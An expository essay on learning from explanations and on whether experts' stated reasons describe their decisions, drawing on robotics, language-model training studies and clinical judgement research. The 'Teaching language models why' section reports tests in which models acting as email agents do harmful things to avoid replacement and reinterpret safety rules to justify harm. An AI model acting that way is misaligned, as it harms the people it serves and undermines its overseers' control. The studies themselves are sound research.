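People can also teach a robot by guiding its arm through a task. Someone who carries a mug across a table may keep it upright every time but pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the laptop is unimportant or the person was concentrating on the mug. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, represent this with a model in which the probability of a path is proportional to

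$$\exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\theta_i\phi_i\Big).$$

Here $\phi_i$ measures a feature of the path, such as distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they paid to it. If $\beta_i$ is zero, the path gives no information about $\theta_i$. Their program finds features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations, marks them as uncertain for the person to see, and prompts the person for more demonstrations.

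Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The experimenters always named the right feature, so the study tested the explanation and not the program's ability to find the gap. When people gave demonstrations after an explanation, the learned reward improved by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst paths. It got worse by 0.018 when they had no guidance, and by 0.016 when they first watched the robot's current behaviour.

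Most of this small gain depended on how the program used the new demonstrations. After naming the laptop, it could give that feature a high $\beta$, on the assumption that people were attending to it. Without this weighting, the reward got worse by 0.017 even after an explanation. When the researchers applied the same weighting to all the conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. The explanation still changed what people did. They mostly reported emphasising the named feature, whereas those who watched the robot often misidentified the problem. Explanations did not significantly reduce workload, and only five of the 12 participants preferred them.

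### Teaching language models why

Developers of large language models now write long documents about how their models should behave. The best-known example is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic published in January and uses to train its Claude models. It describes how Claude should act and explains why. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers split the document into 205 rules and found that newer models broke them much less often than older ones. The comparison doesn't show whether the reasons helped, because much else about the models had also changed.

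Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a language model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences in different ways. One set of documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. The first copy went on to favour affordable options in areas such as art and transport, and the second gave more pro-American answers to political and cultural questions. As in the recruiter example, the stated reason determined which rule the model learned.

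They also tested models acting as a company's email agent, in fictional situations where the agent could do something harmful to avoid being replaced. After training on examples of good behaviour with the reasoning written out, one model misbehaved in 48% of tests and another in 14%. When training on documents about the models' principles came before the examples, the rates were 5% and 7%. The advantage shrank as the number of examples grew, and for one model it almost disappeared.

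These documents contained both rules and reasons, so Li and colleagues also compared five plain rules with two longer versions of equal length, one adding explanations and the other adding more detailed sub-rules. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify causing harm. One model did this in 20% of tests with the plain rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations.

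In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared training on examples of behaviour with and without reasons. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a temptation to act unethically. This reduced misbehaviour in similar tests from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethics behind the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users on their own dilemmas, worked equally well in these tests and better in a broader assessment.

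The results suggest that reasons help a model generalise, but the two sets of responses differed in other ways too. The researchers produced the better set by giving the model extra instructions, which may have improved other aspects of the responses besides the reasoning. Language models wrote the training texts, so these experiments test explanations of a developer's principles, not experts' accounts of their own decisions. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects survived later reinforcement learning, but *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence on later training as mixed.

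### Checking that decisions depend on the reason

A reason in a prompt or a training text does not constrain the model in the way the earlier methods do, because the loss does not measure whether the model's decisions follow from that reason. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may learn to recite a constitution without adopting its values, and the models that reinterpreted their safety rules did so despite having trained on them.

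Researchers can test whether a reason affects a model by changing only the reason, as in the cheese experiment, and checking whether behaviour changes in the way the new reason implies. A stricter test keeps the same value and behaviour in the text but removes the link between them. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, Li and colleagues found that mentioning both was not enough, and that the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value. Researchers can also reverse a reason, as Hyk and Saisubramanian did when they started some runs with the opposite of the user's rules. The reversed rules misled the model until feedback corrected it.

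These tests show that reasons influence a model's behaviour in general, but not that a particular decision depended on the reason the model gave. To test that, a researcher has to change the fact the reason refers to. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the task was to write adverts of no more than 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the better set, but cited its heading, "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length. Another model might write that the adverts are short enough and still have relied on the heading. A researcher could detect this by lengthening the adverts while leaving the heading in place, but not by comparing the model's reasons with an annotator's.

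## Whether experts' stated reasons describe how they decide

People's stated reasons need checking as much as a language model's do. A developer who uses an expert's explanations to make a model decide as the expert does is assuming that experts can report how they decide. This assumption doesn't matter when an explanation states knowledge about the subject. For example, a doctor's statement that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous is true or false however that doctor decides whom to admit. But "this is why I chose this row" is a report about the person's own thinking, and it can be wrong even if the person is sincere and knows the subject well.

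### Judgement analysis

Judgement analysis infers an expert's policy from the expert's decisions. The researcher describes a set of cases by a few features, called cues, and the expert rates each case. A linear regression then finds the weights on the cues that best reproduce the ratings. These weights are the inferred policy, and the researcher compares them with the weights the expert reports.

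Suppose a doctor rates, from 0 to 100, how urgently eight patients need a hospital bed, and says they weigh five signs equally. The ratings below are invented. The last column shows the scores the stated policy would give, with 20 points for each sign present.

| Patient | Low oxygen | Fast breathing | Fever | Cough | Chest pain | Doctor's rating | Stated policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
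| 1 | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | Yes | – | – | – | – | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | 80 | 60 |
| 5 | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | 20 | 40 |
| 6 | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | 60 | 60 |
| 7 | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | 40 | 40 |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 80 | 100 |

Each sign occurs in four patients and no two signs are correlated, so a sign's regression weight is the average rating of patients who have it minus the average of those who don't. The weight is 70 − 30 = 40 for low oxygen, 60 − 40 = 20 for fast breathing, and 50 − 50 = 0 for each of the other three signs. The doctor's ratings depend only on low oxygen and fast breathing, though they still correlate at 0.6 with the stated policy. If the hospital admits anyone rated above 50, a model that followed the stated policy would send home Patient 2, whom the doctor would admit.

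Researchers often use invented "paper" patients because signs occur together in real patients, which makes it harder to separate each sign's effect on a doctor's ratings. The weights fitted to these ratings describe the ratings, not the thinking behind them. A doctor who adds up points could produce the same weights as one who checks oxygen first and then breathing.

The weight experts give each factor can also depend on the question. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* (2018), Irish general practitioners gave more weight to pain and mobility when judging the severity of a patient's back pain, and more weight to motivation when judging the risk of future disability. A doctor's statement that pain matters most could therefore be accurate for judgements of severity but not for judgements of future risk.

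### Reports about mental causes

The best-known evidence against self-reports comes from experiments on everyday judgements. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

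Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people explain a choice, they judge what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs rather than observe their own thinking. They would cite a stocking's knit, for example, rather than its place on a table, because the knit is a more plausible reason for liking it. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people should report the real cause accurately when it is a plausible one, and strangers should be able to guess the causes as well as the people who made the choices.

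Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested both predictions. Women read a job application, and the researchers varied five details: the applicant's looks, her academic record, a spilled cup of coffee, a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who had not seen the application guessed the effects from brief descriptions of the details. The table gives correlations.

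| Quality | Readers' reports with real effects | Readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but observers guessed those effects equally well (0.98). For the other qualities, readers' reports bore little relation to the real effects and still resembled the observers' guesses.

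These correlations are less conclusive than they look, because each one covers only five details and compares group averages. They can't show whether a particular reader knew what had influenced her. Critics also objected to the statistics in several of the studies, and a reanalysis of this experiment found evidence that readers had some access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also admit they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

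Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, noted that nobody was continuing the research in the earlier article their title refers to, even though it was perhaps the most cited article in recent consciousness studies. In their experiments, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs and asked for reasons. Many people did not notice the swap, and their explanations of choices they had never made were very similar to their explanations of real ones.

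Comparing experts' reports with observers' guesses would also be a useful check. Suppose a second radiologist guesses the first one's stated reasons without seeing the first one's decisions. The reasons may then come from their shared training. They could still be medically sound, and a model might improve by learning them, but they would be weak evidence of how the first radiologist decided.

### What doctors know about their own policies

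Doctors have more practice than shoppers at justifying their choices. *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995) applied judgement analysis to GPs' decisions to prescribe certain drugs and their estimates of patients' risk of heart disease. The GPs tended to overrate the importance of some cues.

Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty reported around 1990 that students could often recognise their own inferred policies among other people's, even if they had described them poorly. If experts could do the same, a program could show them several candidate rules and ask which one was theirs. People may know their policies but be bad at expressing them as numbers, though Harries rejected this explanation for the GPs, along with the possibility that the mismatch came from using linear models.

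Harries and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring doctors' self-insight into their treatment decisions*, suggest that GPs know how much attention they pay to each piece of information, but not how much it affects their decisions. The researchers asked 32 GPs to pick out their own policies from sets that included their peers', and recorded which information 30 GPs looked up before deciding on a prescription. The information GPs looked up corresponded to the weights they said they gave it, but not to the weights inferred from their decisions.

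This is a problem for methods that train on regions and passages marked by experts, because the marks may show where an expert looked rather than what changed the verdict. But the expert may have had a good reason to look. A GP might check every patient's blood pressure because an extreme reading would change the prescription. If nobody in the study had an extreme reading, the regression would give blood pressure no weight, and the GP's account would be a better guide to what the GP would prescribe for the rare patient who did.

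### When a model of the expert beats the expert

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether a model inferred from a person's judgments could replace that person. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used 11 scores from a personality test to rate whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was more likely to be psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a regression to each psychologist's ratings without using the patients' actual diagnoses. On average, the psychologists' ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the models' predictions correlated 0.31. Of the 29 models, 86% were more accurate than the psychologist whose ratings they were fitted to. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

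The models won by being consistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on another day, but a regression always gives it the same rating. The model's advantage in correlation is

$$\underbrace{G R_e(1-R_s)}_{\text{gain from consistency}} \;-\; \underbrace{C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}}_{\text{loss of nonlinear skill}}.$$

Here $R_s$ measures how well a linear model predicts the psychologist's ratings, and $R_e$ how well another linear model predicts the diagnoses. $G$ is the correlation between the two models' predictions, and $C$ is the correlation between the parts of the ratings and diagnoses that the models do not predict. On average, $R_s$ was 0.77, $R_e$ was 0.46, $G$ was 0.68 and $C$ was 0.08, which gives a gain of 0.072 and a loss of 0.045. The psychologists therefore had some skill that the linear models did not capture, but inconsistency reduced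 their accuracy by more than this skill added.

Rheumatologists show the same pattern. In *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. IV*, Kirwan and Currey had seven of them assess the same 50 paper patients twice, a year apart. The two sets of judgements correlated at 0.70, while the predictions of their inferred policies correlated at 0.83.

Matching every verdict is the wrong target for a developer who wants to copy an expert if some of the verdicts are slips. A simple model averages out the slips, whereas a flexible network may learn to reproduce them. But even a simple model reproduces the expert's consistent mistakes, including misconceptions that the whole profession shares. A formula fitted directly to the diagnoses correlated with them at 0.46, so reliable outcomes, where they exist, are a better source of weights than experts' ratings.

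The success of Goldberg's models may also have depended little on the psychologists' own weights. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that linear models with random weights could beat human judges, as long as each weight had the correct sign. Dawes (1979), in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, discusses models that weigh every cue equally, including one used to choose bullets for the Denver police. The doctor in the example claimed to weigh all five signs equally. If all five do indicate serious illness, this stated policy might predict deterioration better than the doctor's ratings do, even though it describes those ratings poorly.

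### Inferring a policy from choices

A linear model can't represent a rule such as "any number of dependents counts the same". Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, fit models that can. They used choices between pairs of patients who both needed the one available kidney. Their model first converts each feature of a patient into a score, then adds up the scores and compares the totals. The probability of choosing patient $a$ over patient $b$ is

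$$\sigma\Big(\sum_i \big[h_i(a_i) - h_i(b_i)\big]\Big),$$

where $h_i$ is the curve that converts feature $i$ into a score and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Here a curve can flatten out or jump at a threshold, but it can't change direction. One feature can also change the curves for the others.

Cousins and colleagues prove that this form follows from a few assumptions about how people choose. Two of these are that the order in which the patients appear does not affect the choice, and that a person's probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C determine the probability of choosing A over C.

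In the model of one participant, P4, having any dependents mattered much more than how many there were. The years of life a patient would gain counted only if the patient had no dependents. Drinking mattered a great deal, partly through thresholds, while past crimes hardly mattered. The model predicted 78% of P4's held-out choices, compared with 76% for logistic regression and 70% for a decision tree. The two-point advantage over logistic regression is smaller than the four- or five-point variation between test samples. Across all 15 participants in that study, the model and logistic regression both averaged 90%.

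Accuracy is therefore weak evidence that P4 used thresholds. Cousins and colleagues could check the inferred rules against the true ones only for simulated people. One simulated person gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, to any patient with dependents, and to anyone who had waited more than six years. The model recovered the thresholds for dependents and waiting time, and predicted 76% of choices, compared with 74% for logistic regression.

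But no model of this form can exactly represent the simulated person's rule about years of life, which gives one point to whichever patient in a pair would gain more years. Suppose three patients would gain 15, 10 and 5 years. In the model, the difference in points between the first and third patients must equal the sum of the differences between the first and second and between the second and third. If each of those is one point, the total is two, but the rule gives only one. So even a model that is more accurate than its rivals can describe part of the decision wrongly.

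People's explanations of their decisions can suggest which models to try. Cousins and colleagues took their simulated people's rules from interviews in an earlier study, where participants described how they would allocate kidneys. They also drew on such accounts when choosing curves and thresholds. Explanations can also identify a consideration missing from the data, or separate two features that always occur together.

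Choices alone also can't show whether people endorse the rules they follow. P4 might be surprised to learn that a third dependent makes almost no difference to their choices, and might want to change the rule. Cousins and colleagues ask whether an AI system should copy the process people actually use or an idealised version of it. Their own assumptions are closer to the idealised version, because they exclude some inconsistencies that real people show.

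Researchers can test an expert's stated reason on new choices. If P4 says that the number of dependents doesn't matter as long as a patient has at least one, a researcher can present pairs of patients who differ only in having one dependent or three. P4 should choose each about equally often. If P4 keeps choosing the patient with three, the stated rule is wrong.

### Errors that come from giving feedback

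Even an expert with accurate reasons can harm a model when correcting it. Suppose a sentiment classifier treats "unpredictable" as a sign of a good film, and an expert sees it classify a complaint about unpredictable acting as praise. Making the classifier ignore the word fixes that error. But if the word had helped with 30 other reviews and caused errors on only ten, ignoring it could make the classifier less accurate overall.

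In 2019, Tongshuang Wu, Daniel Weld and Jeffrey Heer found that this kind of local editing, in which people add and remove features interactively, did not improve sentiment classifiers on average and could make them worse on new texts. A program could guard against this by showing users how each edit affects held-out cases before they accept it. Some users would keep a harmful edit anyway, like the students in the study that preceded CoExplain who preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones.

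The order in which people see a program's mistakes could also affect their feedback. An earlier study found that people who saw a system succeed at first relied on it too much later, but participants in that study could not correct the system's outputs. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested the effect of order with 713 people who believed they were debugging a face detector. Participants had six seconds per blurred photograph to confirm the detector's box or move it onto the face.

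In one experiment, the detector's errors came mostly early, mostly late or evenly throughout, depending on the group. The boxes people confirmed or moved covered 75% to 76% of the face in all three groups. In the other experiment, the detector seemed to improve, stay the same or get worse after an update, and the figure was 78% in every group. The clearest effect of order was on difficult images with a misplaced box, where people who saw most errors early agreed with the detector slightly less. Image difficulty mattered much more. In the first experiment, people covered 88% of the face in easy images and 62% in difficult ones. Finding a face requires no expertise, so the study doesn't show how order would affect a radiologist who spends several minutes on each scan.

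Giving feedback may also change people's opinion of the system. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, conclude that correcting objective errors lowers both trust and perceived accuracy. Their new evidence is weaker than this conclusion. In their first experiment, 107 people reviewed a simulated face detector whose accuracy stayed at 80%. Some only said whether each result was correct, and others also redrew the detector's boxes. Those who redrew boxes were more likely to think the detector had got worse, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their trust or their estimates of its accuracy.

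In two further experiments, 144 online workers and 94 students reviewed a program that classified textbook passages as history or computer science. Some also chose the five words they thought best explained the classification. This had no significant effect on their trust in the program or their estimates of its accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that choosing words feels less like correcting mistakes, because there is no single right list. But the tasks also differed in other ways, such as the time each item took.

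The more consistent finding is that people misjudged whether the systems were changing. On average, they thought the face detector became less accurate over three rounds and the text classifier more accurate, though neither changed. An expert's impression that a model has improved after feedback is therefore poor evidence that the corrections worked.

### Experts who disagree about the reasons

Kirwan, Chaput De Saintonge and colleagues, in *Clinical judgement analysis*, found that rheumatologists each had a different policy for judging changes in rheumatoid arthritis. Some with similar policies still disagreed because they applied them inconsistently. Averaging several judgements from the same doctor would reduce the inconsistency but leave the differences in policy.

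Experts who differ in this way can still give identical labels. If one recruiter accepted anyone with a doctorate and another accepted anyone with a long publication list, they would agree about all six applicants in the opening section. Averaging their weights would give the "both required" rule, which rejects some people one of the recruiters would accept.

Averaging experts' verdicts has a better record. In Goldberg's study, the average rating of all 29 psychologists correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for a typical psychologist. Fitting a regression to the averaged ratings did not improve them, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. But averaging requires every expert to judge every case.

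Dix and colleagues would give more weight to explanations from people with more expertise, but those people can be hard to identify. Goldberg found that neither a psychologist's consistency with a linear policy nor agreement with the group reliably identified the best judge. If outcomes are available, a developer can test each expert's reasons against them. Kidney allocation has no correct answer to test against, so someone has to decide whose values the model should follow. Cousins and colleagues fit a separate model to each person, which preserves their disagreements without resolving them.

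Experts can sometimes narrow their differences once they see them. Kirwan and Currey, in *Analysis of clinical judgment helps to improve agreement*, report that experienced rheumatologists still differed widely after long discussions aimed at consensus. Three of them came to agree more closely over several months in a hospital clinic, using computer analyses of their policies as feedback. Closer agreement gives a developer fewer conflicting reasons to reconcile, though the experts' policies may still be wrong.

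In argument-based learning, experts already explain what separates two difficult cases, and a program could ask for similar explanations when experts' reasons conflict. If one recruiter cites doctorates and another cites long publication lists, the program should ask both about an applicant with a doctorate and few publications, because their reasons lead to different verdicts on that person.
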